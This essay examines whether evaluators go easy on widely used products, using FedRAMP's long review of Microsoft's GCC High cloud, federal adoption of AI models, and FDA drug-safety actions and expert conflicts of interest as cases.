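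FedRAMP soon had a backlog, so many agencies did their own reviews first. The vendor hired an outside firm to assess the product, and the agency then evaluated it against FedRAMP's standards. If the agency was satisfied, it could start using the product before FedRAMP did its own review. In the meantime, FedRAMP's website listed the product as "in process", and other agencies could adopt it too.

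Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Office 365 services, including email and the meeting software Teams, for some of the government's most sensitive unpublished data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's review began that April.

### Five years without the diagrams

FedRAMP requires vendors to encrypt data while it moves between servers. The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show each step of the data's path and how the vendor protects it. Microsoft said drawing them for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online.

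Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted as it moved. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams were never as detailed as they wanted. The review never got beyond the email service.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole emails from senior officials. A White House security official then called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, who concluded that he had to hold all vendors to the same standards and that the White House would support him if he did.

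That October, Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending its review of GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but they still didn't have the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted authorisation, it would have to start again.

In December 2023, the two sides met at GSA's headquarters. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High, sat beside Microsoft's representative, John Bergin. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the reviews that Justice and the outside assessor had already done. Two attendees said Rogers supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Former government employees said she kept pressing FedRAMP to finish.

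Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence, but managed to examine only Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. FedRAMP authorised GCC High on December 26, 2024.

### The same verdict with a different decision

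| Date | What the reviewers concluded | What FedRAMP did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Key documents were missing | Continued the review while agencies used the product |
| October 2023 | Too much was unknown to see the security gaps | Ended the review |
| Late 2024 | They had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" | Authorised the product with conditions |

The second team's findings were as harsh as the first team's. When ProPublica read them to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said they sounded like a reason to reject a product. But the team also gave a reason for approval in its summary, writing that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". It decided that authorisation with continued oversight was a "better value".

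By the strict definition, the reviewers were not lenient, because they did not soften their verdict. FedRAMP also shared some of their doubts in a report attached to its approval, where it listed the product's deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to study the documents carefully and take any questions to Microsoft. But an agency that checked only whether FedRAMP had approved GCC High would have missed that warning.

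One case can't show whether FedRAMP would have rejected an obscure product on the same evidence. Around 2020, government investigators found that agencies' own reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many of those products despite missing details, so Microsoft was not the only vendor approved with an incomplete file. But the reviewers recorded existing use as a reason for this decision, which is unusually direct evidence that the product's success affected the outcome.

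### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute but blames FedRAMP for much of it. Bergin compared the requests for diagrams to a "rock fetching exercise", in which something was always missing because there was no standard for the diagrams. The company says it found other ways to supply the information and never received the feedback in the 2024 summary.

In *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), a Microsoft vice president calls the reporting "flawed" and describes the review as comprehensive. Lorimer says that vendors of large cloud services normally go back and forth with reviewers, and FedRAMP often authorises products with a plan for fixing the remaining problems. He adds that the agencies themselves make the final decision to accept the risk.

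Former reviewers say that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, though Microsoft may be right that FedRAMP should have set a clearer standard. The second team reached much the same verdict without relying on the diagrams, so a disagreement over how to draw them can't explain the whole result. Lorimer's post doesn't address that team's findings.

ProPublica doesn't report a successful attack on GCC High itself. But in 2025, Justice Department officials learned from earlier ProPublica reporting that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the system, although the department required US citizens for such work. Microsoft's written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers. The company says it had told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

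### What the assessors said in private

Microsoft hired and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, much as issuers pay rating agencies. FedRAMP knew assessors might be afraid to upset a client, so it encouraged them to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to put in their official reports.

According to a former FedRAMP reviewer cited in ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), two firms used this channel in 2020. Coalfire, the first assessor, and Kratos, its replacement, both said it was nearly impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. The reviewer said both firms recommended the product anyway.

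Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Kratos says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. It doesn't regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel, and Microsoft says it knows of no such channel. FedRAMP was unhappy with Kratos and ordered it to take corrective action, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

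If the former reviewer is right, the official reports were milder than the assessors' real opinions. That would be leniency in the strict sense, and it would undermine Bergin's argument that FedRAMP should have accepted the assessors' conclusions. But the evidence is one unnamed person's account. A firm that depends on Microsoft's fees might also have been just as lenient with a less successful client that paid the same amount.

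People who worked with FedRAMP said the private channel revealed problems the government might otherwise never have known about. It let assessors warn the government without risking a contract. But it also made mild reports easier to write, since assessors who had already warned FedRAMP privately could feel they had done their duty. Agencies that read only the report would not get the warning.

GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the channel. It said assessors should record such problems as formal findings so that the vendor can fix them. That would be better for everyone who relies on the report, but assessors would still fear losing the client. GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their professional obligations.

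### When keeping a flawed product is the right decision

An organisation that already uses a flawed product should withdraw it when

expected harm of keeping it > cost of removing it.

The harm here is the extra harm from keeping the product rather than replacing it. The Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres, so returning to them might have increased the risk. The cost of removal includes moving data, retraining staff and interrupting work, but not money already spent on the product, because removing it won't recover that money.

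Suppose a flawed cloud service has a 5% chance each year of causing a breach at any agency that uses it, a breach costs the agency $20 million, and agencies would otherwise keep the service for four years. The expected harm is 0.05 × $20 million × 4, or $4 million per agency. An agency that hasn't adopted the service can choose a safer one for an extra $1 million. An agency that already depends on it would have to spend $6 million to switch.

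| Situation | Expected harm of using it | Cost of avoiding or removing it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agencies are considering it | $80 million | $20 million | Reject it |
| 2 agencies depend on it | $8 million | $12 million | Keep it |
| 20 agencies depend on it | $80 million | $120 million | Keep it |
| 20 agencies depend on it, and its popularity doubles the chance of a breach | $160 million | $120 million | Remove it |

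Going from 2 agencies to 20 multiplies both the cost of removing the service and the harm from keeping it by ten, so the decision stays the same. The decision changes because the agencies have come to depend on the service, which makes avoiding it six times as expensive. More users make removal less attractive only if the cost of removal grows faster than the harm. That could happen if all the agencies needed the same few specialists to help them switch. But the harm could also grow faster, because a service that holds the data of 20 agencies is a better target for hackers.

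Keeping a flawed product can therefore be sensible, and repairing it may be better. If $1 million of repairs per agency halved the risk, each agency would avoid $2 million of expected harm and come out $1 million ahead. FedRAMP's conditions could have worked this way. We can't check whether authorising GCC High was the right decision, because ProPublica's account doesn't estimate either side of the inequality. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team couldn't quantify what it didn't know.

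None of this justifies changing the finding, because the service has the same flaw in every row of the table and all the agencies need to know about it, though for different reasons. Suppose reviewers wanted to spare existing users trouble and described the flaw so mildly that the expected harm looked like $500,000 per agency. An agency that had not yet adopted the service would then refuse to pay $1 million for the safer one. It would take on $4 million of expected harm as a result, and later it too would find the flawed service expensive to leave. Existing users would also have less reason to pay for repairs.

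The example also suggests an option between full approval and withdrawal, in which the government lets existing users stay but closes the product to new ones until the vendor fixes it. The reason FedRAMP's reviewers recorded justifies only letting existing users stay, since an agency that wasn't using GCC High would not have been hurt by its withdrawal. But the authorisation also covered new customers. ProPublica doesn't say whether FedRAMP's rules would have allowed one limited to existing users.

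### How use during the review decides its outcome

In early 2020, when the Justice Department had just approved GCC High, rejecting it would have caused relatively little disruption. The department's approval encouraged other agencies to adopt the product. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High to them as meeting those standards, though FedRAMP had not authorised it. Boeing was one of the buyers. When the review dragged on, some contractors worried that they were breaking the rules and could lose their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

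Each new user made rejecting Microsoft's government cloud more disruptive, so the reviewers became less able to act on the evidence they were gathering during those years. A vendor in this position has less reason to answer difficult questions quickly, because it can keep selling while the reviewers wait.

Microsoft may not have delayed on purpose. Bergin complained to a Justice official that the lack of authorisation was holding back sales, and some customers were confused and concerned about the long review. Engineers who had worked on Microsoft's cloud services also said the company struggled to map its own systems, which it had built partly on decades-old software. The delay probably had technical causes too, but it made the product harder to reject regardless.

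Each decision to keep a product because of removal costs may be right on its own, but if vendors expect reviewers to weigh those costs only at the end, they will try to get their products into use before the review is over. Limiting use during the review avoids much of this problem. If only 2 of the 20 agencies in the example had been allowed to try the service, the government would have been left with an expected harm of $8 million instead of $80 million.

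Other pressures pushed FedRAMP towards approval. Rogers had won praise for modernising the Justice Department's technology, and she would have been the official to blame if hackers had broken into a system that FedRAMP never authorised. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says that the hiring was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High and that she stands by her evaluation.

FedRAMP was also short of staff. ProPublica concludes that it approved the product partly because it lacked the resources to continue its review. The Trump administration's deep cuts came later, so they don't explain the approval, but they make its conditions harder to enforce. By early 2026, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. Former employees called it little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA said its oversight had become stronger.

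FedRAMP has recently sounded stricter. In July 2026, Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies (Nextgov/FCW, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). His team had found slow repairs, among other problems, in GCC High in 2024. In summer 2026, FedRAMP also threatened to revoke the certification of vendors that had not answered its security messages (FedRAMP, 2026). It doesn't say how many agencies relied on those vendors' products, so the threat doesn't show that FedRAMP would remove a product as widely used as GCC High.

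### AI tools that agencies adopted first

AI companies have offered the US government very low prices. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sell its Grok 4 model to agencies for 42 cents until March 2027, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Agencies could later upgrade to versions in line with FedRAMP's standards (GSA, 2025). In 2026 xAI was pursuing authorisation at FedRAMP's "High" level with the Agriculture Department's support, a process that could take a couple of years. The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the government's personnel office were already using Grok to varying degrees by then, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

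This resembles the early stage of the GCC High case, but with important differences. After Grok posted antisemitic content, GSA's AI safety team tested it before the deal, and GSA concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. Grok was also far from universal in government, where ChatGPT and Claude were more prominent. There is no evidence so far that agencies' use of Grok has made a review more lenient.

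Notice & Comment, a legal blog, argues that agencies should stop using a model once evidence shows that its risks are incompatible with the government's standards, even if the model has useful features. Such a firm rule can be expensive when agencies already depend on the model, but vendors would gain less from selling to agencies early.

In *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*, OpenAI made a similar offer, giving every federal agency access to ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. OpenAI later announced FedRAMP approval at the "Moderate" level. Agencies could have done their own reviews before then, so the order of events doesn't prove that they used the product without any review.

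Low prices can lead to dependence. ProPublica reports that Microsoft once gave agencies a free security upgrade that was cumbersome and costly to replace when the trial ended, so they had little choice but to pay. Microsoft says its only aim was to help the government defend itself against foreign hackers. According to GSA, a newer September 2026 agreement with OpenAI halves the price of usage and requires no minimum spending. The terms make leaving easier, but an agency that has built its daily work around ChatGPT would still have to rebuild that work.

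AI models also change much faster than office software. FedRAMP authorises a cloud service, and the vendor can then offer new models through it. Agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this way in August 2026, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The government had tested GPT-5.6 separately. During that testing, OpenAI limited the model to a preview with 20 partners (The Next Web, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). Few customers could come to depend on it before the tests ended, and the delay gave rivals time to court the same customers. Microsoft had faced much less of that pressure because agencies could use GCC High throughout its review.

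Faster reviews would also help by leaving less time for dependence to build up, but only if reviewers still have time to find the flaws. FedRAMP's new "20x" process is meant to speed up reviews. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that in November 2026 the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at roughly the old Moderate level.

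The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is to remove an AI model already in wide use, though the cause was a dispute over contract terms, not an evaluator's finding. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), senior Pentagon official Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September.

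The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. In October, the technology chief of Palantir, whose military software had used Claude, said that replacing it had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Still, the Pentagon removed a deeply embedded model in about eight months once its leaders decided to, which suggests that AI models may be easier to replace than an office system that holds years of emails and documents.

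Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. In terms of the inequality, keeping a second model ready takes resources up front but makes the first easier to remove, so an agency can act on a bad finding that it would otherwise have to tolerate.

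## Sales, scrutiny and paid experts: drug safety after approval

A medicine, like Microsoft's government cloud, can be widely used long before anyone knows its worst flaws. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known risks, and it keeps weighing them while the drug is on the market. Prescription numbers and the dates of safety warnings are on record, so researchers can study whether the FDA treats popular drugs more leniently.

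### How harms come to light

Clinical trials miss some harms. They usually enrol too few patients to catch rare harms and often end too early to catch ones that develop slowly, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug, such as those with other illnesses.

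To track a drug's safety after approval, the FDA relies on further trials, studies that follow patients in ordinary care, and reports of suspected side effects. A company that learns of a serious harm not mentioned on the drug's label must report it within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also send in reports but don't have to. In the mid-2000s the FDA received more than 400,000 reports a year.

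FDA staff sometimes adjust for a drug's popularity by dividing the number of reported cases of a side effect by a measure of the drug's use, such as the number of prescriptions. The result, called a reporting rate, is a better guide than a raw count, but it doesn't give the side effect's true frequency because nobody knows what share of cases goes unreported.

If the evidence is worrying enough, the label may change, the company may restrict who can get the drug, or the drug may leave the market. The strongest label change is a boxed warning, which warns of risks of serious injury or death. Companies also cannot run short "reminder" advertisements for a drug that has one.

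In 2006 the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval, but it had no explicit power to order most lesser measures, so it negotiated them with the company. Between 2000 and early 2006, ten drugs left the US market for safety reasons, and the companies withdrew all ten voluntarily. The FDA had used its power of immediate suspension only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. A 2007 law gave the agency wider powers, including new ways to require studies after approval.

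According to GAO, the FDA considers how severe the disease is, how well the drug works, what the alternatives are and how widely people use the drug. Wide use could make the agency stricter, because more people are at risk. It could also make the agency more tolerant, because more patients would have to switch drugs. The difficulty of removing Microsoft's cloud protected it in a similar way. GAO doesn't say which effect is stronger.

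### More prescriptions, more boxed warnings

Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, studied all the drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted to the FDA between May 1981 and February 2006 and later sold. Drugs with more prescriptions early on were more likely to get a boxed warning, the opposite of what we would expect if the FDA simply went easy on popular drugs. *Comprehension of Top 200 Prescribed Drugs in the US* counted boxed warnings on 81 of the 200 most prescribed drugs.

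The exposure effect would produce this result. Suppose that one person in 10,000 develops a certain kind of liver failure each year, and that two drugs each double the risk. A million people take the popular drug and 20,000 take the obscure one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every case is reported.

| Drug | Patients | Cases expected without the drug | Cases seen | Chance of seeing that many by luck |
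|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | Practically zero |
| Obscure | 20,000 | 2 | 4 | About 14% |

Now suppose the regulator favours the popular drug. It warns about an obscure drug if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, but it warns about a popular one only if that figure is below 0.1%. It will still warn about the popular drug and not the obscure one. A researcher who counted warnings would conclude that the regulator was harder on popular drugs, although it had demanded stronger evidence against them.

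Begosh and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that popularity doesn't protect drugs enough to keep them from getting warnings, but it can't show whether the FDA judged each danger signal fairly. To determine that, a researcher would need to know what evidence the agency had about each drug at each date, and whether it acted on weaker evidence when the drug was obscure.

Popularity may also make a drug more dangerous for the average patient. David, Markowitz and Richards-Shubik (2010), in *The Effects of Pharmaceutical Marketing and Promotion on Adverse Drug Events*, describe how this could happen. Their model scores each patient from 0 to 1 on how much the drug would help them and on how safe it would be for them. The patient's distance from a perfect match is

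z = √((1 − benefit)² + (1 − safety)²).

A patient with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a distance of 0.22, while one with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 has a distance of 0.64. Doctors prescribe the drug to patients whose distance is below some limit, and promotion raises that limit. If the limit rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the second patient gets the drug too. This increases both sales and the share of patients who are a poor match for the drug.

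In this model the regulator cares only about patients' welfare, yet heavily promoted drugs can still have more problems. David and colleagues found some evidence in real data that more promotion led to more reports of side effects, but only for certain medical conditions.

Begosh and colleagues also found more boxed warnings on orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. These drugs have few users, so wide use can't explain the additional warnings. The drugs may be more toxic, or, when patients have no alternative, the FDA may accept greater dangers and use the warning to make them clear.

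### Uneven warnings among similar drugs

Drugs in the same class work in a similar way and often share the same risks, so comparing them removes some of the differences between medicines. In *Different black box warning labeling for same-class drugs* (2011), Orestis Panagiotou and colleagues started with 20 top-selling drugs of 2008, each from a different class. Ten of the 20 had a boxed warning. They then examined the labels of all 176 drugs in those classes.

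In 9 of the 20 classes, some drugs had a boxed warning that others lacked. For 10 of these 15 warnings, the other drugs' labels mentioned the risk less prominently, and for 5 they didn't mention it at all. When a warning spread from one drug to another in its class, the median delay was 66 months. The delays ranged from 2 months to 14 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs warning* (2011).

Seven of the 176 drugs had left the market for safety reasons. The reason for the withdrawal became a boxed warning on another drug in the class in only two cases. Some differences within a class may be justified, since one drug can be safer than the others. When a difference is justified, Panagiotou and colleagues want the label to explain why.

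These results show that similar drugs can carry quite different warnings for years, but not that the best-selling drug in each class got the mildest label. The study also had no poorly selling classes for comparison, because all 20 contained a top seller.

A follow-up study could check whether the best-selling drug in a class tends to get a shared warning before or after the other drugs. The best-seller's warning should come earlier, because more people take the drug. If it came later, that would be a stronger sign of leniency than any count of warnings.

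### What experts with company ties wrote

Doctors also learn about a drug's risks from articles by medical experts, many of whom have worked for drug companies or received money from them. Several studies have compared the opinions of experts with and without these ties. The experts with ties were in a similar position to a paid AI evaluator, although they were commenting on published evidence and had no contract to look for flaws.

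Varenicline is a Pfizer drug that helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in May 2006 and later warned of possible side effects, including psychiatric and heart problems. For *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline*, Fabbri, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2021) collected 221 opinion pieces and informal reviews published up to February 2019, 131 of which discussed the psychiatric risk.

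| Position on the psychiatric risk | Ties to drug companies | No ties | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an important risk | 5 | 24 | 18 |
| Minimised the risk | 33 | 11 | 5 |
| Not enough information | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Unclear | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 49 | 49 | 33 |

Only 10% of the articles with ties said there was an important risk, compared with 49% of those without. The odds that an article minimised the risk were about 8.5 times as high for articles with ties (33 to 16) as for all the others (16 to 66). Leaving out the articles with no disclosure reduced this ratio only to 7.1. For heart problems, the ratio was 4.0. Nearly all the ties were to Pfizer, so the study couldn't show whether money from other drug companies made a similar difference.

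The people who classified the articles could see the authors' disclosures, which may have influenced how they read an ambiguous sentence. A study of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone avoided this problem. A 2007 analysis of 42 pooled trials had linked the drug to heart attacks and started a fierce argument. Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, reviewed 202 articles that discussed this risk. One researcher recorded the authors' financial ties and blocked them out of the text, and then two others judged each article's position without seeing them.

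The researchers looked for conflicts of interest in the authors' other publications from about the same time and online, as well as in each article's own disclosures. Of 90 articles with conflicts, 21 didn't disclose them, and 3 of those 21 stated that there were none.

The main analysis counted each of 180 authors once. Of the 31 who thought rosiglitazone did not raise the risk of heart attacks, 27 had ties to its manufacturer, compared with 13 of the 65 who thought it did. The reported rate ratio was 4.29 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 7.02). The ratio was 3.38 for ties to any maker of diabetes drugs.

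These ratios compare how common ties were among authors on each side. We can also use the same data to compare the opinions of authors with and without ties. Among authors who took a side, 27 of the 40 with ties to the manufacturer defended the drug's safety (68%), compared with 4 of the 56 without such ties (7%). These percentages leave out the 84 neutral authors, so they exaggerate how divided the whole field was.

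Money may also make experts tougher on a competitor's product. Of 29 articles that strongly recommended switching to the rival drug pioglitazone, 25 had authors with ties to its makers. But most authors with those ties had also worked with GlaxoSmithKline, so Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the two influences.

*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* (Rattinger and Bero, 2009) records both the results and the conclusions of 61 trials of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. In nine trials, the conclusion favoured the drug although it had controlled blood sugar no better than the alternative, or worse. Another four had good results but a neutral conclusion. Some of these trials focused on other outcomes, such as cholesterol, which may explain a few of the mismatches.

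The conclusions also tended to favour the company that had funded the trial. Of the 30 trials funded by a maker of one of the two drugs, 26 favoured that type of drug, compared with 1 of the 6 funded by a competing company. Six trials is a very small sample, and companies may choose to fund trials they expect to favour their products.

### Did the money change their minds?

Companies may hire experts who already agree with them, as Fabbri et al. and Wang et al. both acknowledge. Such hiring could produce a large difference even if payments never changed anybody's opinion.

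For example, a company might hire 30 of the 50 experts who believe a drug is safe and 5 of the 50 who believe it is dangerous. Then 86% of the experts with ties to the company would say the drug is safe, compared with 31% of those without ties, even though none of the 100 had changed their mind.

Researchers could test this by comparing each expert's opinion before and after the first payment. If experts became milder after being hired, and similar experts who were not hired did not, that would suggest the money mattered. Neither study made this comparison. Both checked whether the pattern changed after the FDA changed its position on the drug, and it stayed about the same. That doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's opinion, since experts hired for opinions they already held could also have kept them.

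Medical speciality is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that heart specialists are less likely than diabetes specialists to have ties to makers of diabetes drugs, and may also worry more about heart attacks. The two groups could therefore disagree about rosiglitazone even if money had no influence on them.

Whether a company hires experts who already like its drug or persuades them by paying them matters less to readers than to the experts' reputations. If the company pays experts who like its drug to speak and write more, the published opinions will be milder than those of the whole profession, even if every author is sincere. Efing and Hau's study of credit ratings has the same difficulty, because a bank can choose the agency that already prefers its bonds. An AI developer could likewise choose an evaluator whose methods tend to give mild results.

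Fabbri and colleagues did not find that varenicline articles by authors with ties got significantly more attention in the news or on social media, though they compared only 100 articles. They suggest that an author can also reach a favourable conclusion by citing selectively. In an earlier study of influenza drug reviews, researchers could predict a review's conclusions just from which papers it cited and left out.

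The experts with ties who had minimised varenicline's psychiatric risks may have been closer to the truth than their critics. The FDA gave the drug a boxed warning for psychiatric side effects in 2009 but removed it in December 2016, after a large trial suggested that the risk was lower than the agency had suspected. The manufacturers had run that trial at the FDA's request, and some people at an FDA hearing objected that it was too small to settle the question of rare, serious harms.

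None of these studies compares drugs with different sales. They are evidence about experts' ties to a company, so they are more relevant to whether fees make people lenient than to whether success itself does.

### Vioxx and rosiglitazone

Rofecoxib, a best-selling painkiller sold as Vioxx, went on sale in the US in 1999. By 2001 the FDA's safety staff were analysing reports of serious heart problems among its users, but concluded that the reports could not establish that Vioxx was the cause. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004 because of its risks to the heart and circulation. At a congressional hearing that November, critics alleged that the FDA had not acted quickly enough on the evidence it obtained in 2001.

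The delay doesn't prove that the agency was protecting a popular drug. Many people who take arthritis medicine are old, and many old people have heart attacks anyway. Suppose a million patients would normally have 10,000 heart attacks a year and a drug raises this to 12,000. Nobody can tell which 2,000 the drug caused. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect 1.2 heart attacks a year instead of 1, and would have no reason to report anything unusual.

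The exposure effect is therefore strongest for harms that are rare without the drug and easy to connect with it. If a drug makes an already common harm more frequent, millions of people can use it and there may still be few clear warning signs. The same is probably true of AI. Users can see that something is wrong if a chatbot prints a recipe for a poison, but they may not notice if it makes slightly more mistakes than a professional would.

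Rosiglitazone became popular while a suspected harm remained uncertain for years. In 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term study of the drug's effects on the heart (Lebovitz, 2019, *Thiazolidinediones*). The main results of that study, RECORD, came out in 2009. In the meantime rosiglitazone became one of the most widely prescribed diabetes drugs, and *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010) calls it a blockbuster.

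The 2007 analysis that started the public argument found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than with a placebo or other diabetes drugs. The confidence interval was wide, from 3% to 98%. That July, the FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk of heart problems and 22 to 1 that it should stay on the market.

In those votes, the advisers gave a harsh verdict and then made a mild decision. The two aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the advisers also had to consider the drug's benefits. The votes alone can't show whether they would have been as patient with a less popular drug.

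The FDA put a boxed warning on rosiglitazone in 2007. Just before the agency's first safety alert, the drug had accounted for 14.8% of diabetes prescriptions in the US health service for military veterans. Its share later fell to 2.9%, according to Chicago Booth's description of a study of more than 550,000 of the service's patients. So a manufacturer has a lot to lose from a harsh verdict. But doctors at the veterans' service are on salaries and have less to gain from drug companies than other doctors do, so the fall may have been smaller or slower elsewhere.

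RECORD found no increase in heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease compared with standard diabetes drugs. Even so, in July 2010 the FDA asked a 33-member panel whether rosiglitazone should be withdrawn. The agency later had the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examine the RECORD data independently. The institute confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

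Lebovitz concludes that damage to the heart from rosiglitazone is "no longer" a significant issue and that regulators' concerns were greatly exaggerated. He argues for wider use of this class of drugs, though he accepts that they can cause other problems, including heart failure and broken bones. But if he is right about heart attacks, the experts with ties to GlaxoSmithKline had the better answer to the question Wang and colleagues studied.

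An expert who defended rosiglitazone only because GlaxoSmithKline paid him would have been lenient even if he turned out to be right. Likewise, a drug's later withdrawal does not prove that its defenders were lenient.

### The office that approved the drug

In 2006, the FDA's Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve drugs and what to do if they later seemed dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety analysed reports of harm but could only give advice. The approval office had 715 staff and the safety office had 106. A common complaint about this arrangement is that officials must admit they may have been wrong to approve a drug before they can act against it.

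GAO found that the FDA had no clear criteria for when to take which action, and that the safety office's role was poorly defined. Safety staff complained that some of their reports fell into a "black hole". The safety office couldn't list the actions its staff had recommended in 2004 because it didn't keep track of them. GAO didn't evaluate the science behind the approval office's decisions, and it didn't conclude that the office was biased.

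The painkiller Bextra shows how a disagreement between the two offices could delay a warning. In March 2004 safety staff recommended a boxed warning after estimating that serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common with Bextra as with similar drugs. The approval office's reviewers disagreed at first and asked for another analysis, which compared Bextra with several similar drugs. About five months after the recommendation, they agreed that a boxed warning was needed. In 2005 the company withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request, partly because of the skin reactions.

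The approval office could also keep safety staff's criticism of a drug from the agency's outside advisers. Safety staff had recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava because of liver damage, but the approval office didn't let them present their analysis to the advisers at a March 2003 meeting about the drug. The office said some of their cases weren't acute liver failure and the drug hadn't caused others. Senior officials, including managers in the safety office, also disagreed with the staff's conclusion, so this may have been an ordinary scientific dispute.

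In February 2004 the FDA stopped a safety specialist from presenting an analysis that linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approval office considered the analysis too preliminary and asked outside experts to review the cases again. That October the FDA asked for boxed warnings about the risk. The director of the approval office and the head of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO that restricting the presentation had been a mistake.

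There are also good reasons to give one office the final say. The director of the approval office told GAO that its doctors could weigh a drug's safety against its benefits, the severity of the disease and the other treatments available. An office that looks only for harm might remove drugs that patients need. Staff in both offices said they agreed most of the time.

The FDA called GAO's conclusions reasonable and consistent with changes it had begun or planned, but did not comment on the recommendations. The FDA had recently set up a board to oversee important safety decisions. GAO thought the board could help but would not solve the FDA's problem tracking safety concerns.

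Officials may be reluctant to admit a mistake about any drug, whatever its sales. This would make them more lenient towards popular drugs only if they found it harder to admit a mistake that had affected millions of people. That is plausible, but they might also be more afraid of a scandal over a famous drug.

The approval office also got more than half of its 2005 budget from fees paid by drug companies. Congress introduced these fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster. They resemble the fees that borrowers pay rating agencies, but a drug company that dislikes the FDA's verdict can't go to another US regulator, so the FDA has less reason than a rating agency to fear losing a client.

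The evidence is mixed on whether drug safety got worse after the fees began. Begosh and colleagues found no significant change in how often new drugs got boxed warnings, though the paper lists Begosh as working at the FDA. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted 26.7 new boxed warnings and withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, compared with 21.2 before it. Even if the increase is real, the FDA may have approved drugs too quickly, or it may have become better at finding and acting on problems after approval.

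### Newer figures, and the missing test of revenue

Researchers had another chance to look for changes after a 2007 law widened the FDA's powers. In February 2026, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a study of 560 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. By the end of 2024, 130 of them (23%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning or covered by a safety announcement. Only 1.4% of the products were withdrawn, according to AJMC.

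The new powers didn't clearly make the FDA act sooner. It acted within five years on 20.7% of the products approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Among the products it acted on within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The FDA may have started dealing with early problems faster, or the newer products may have had problems that were easier to spot.

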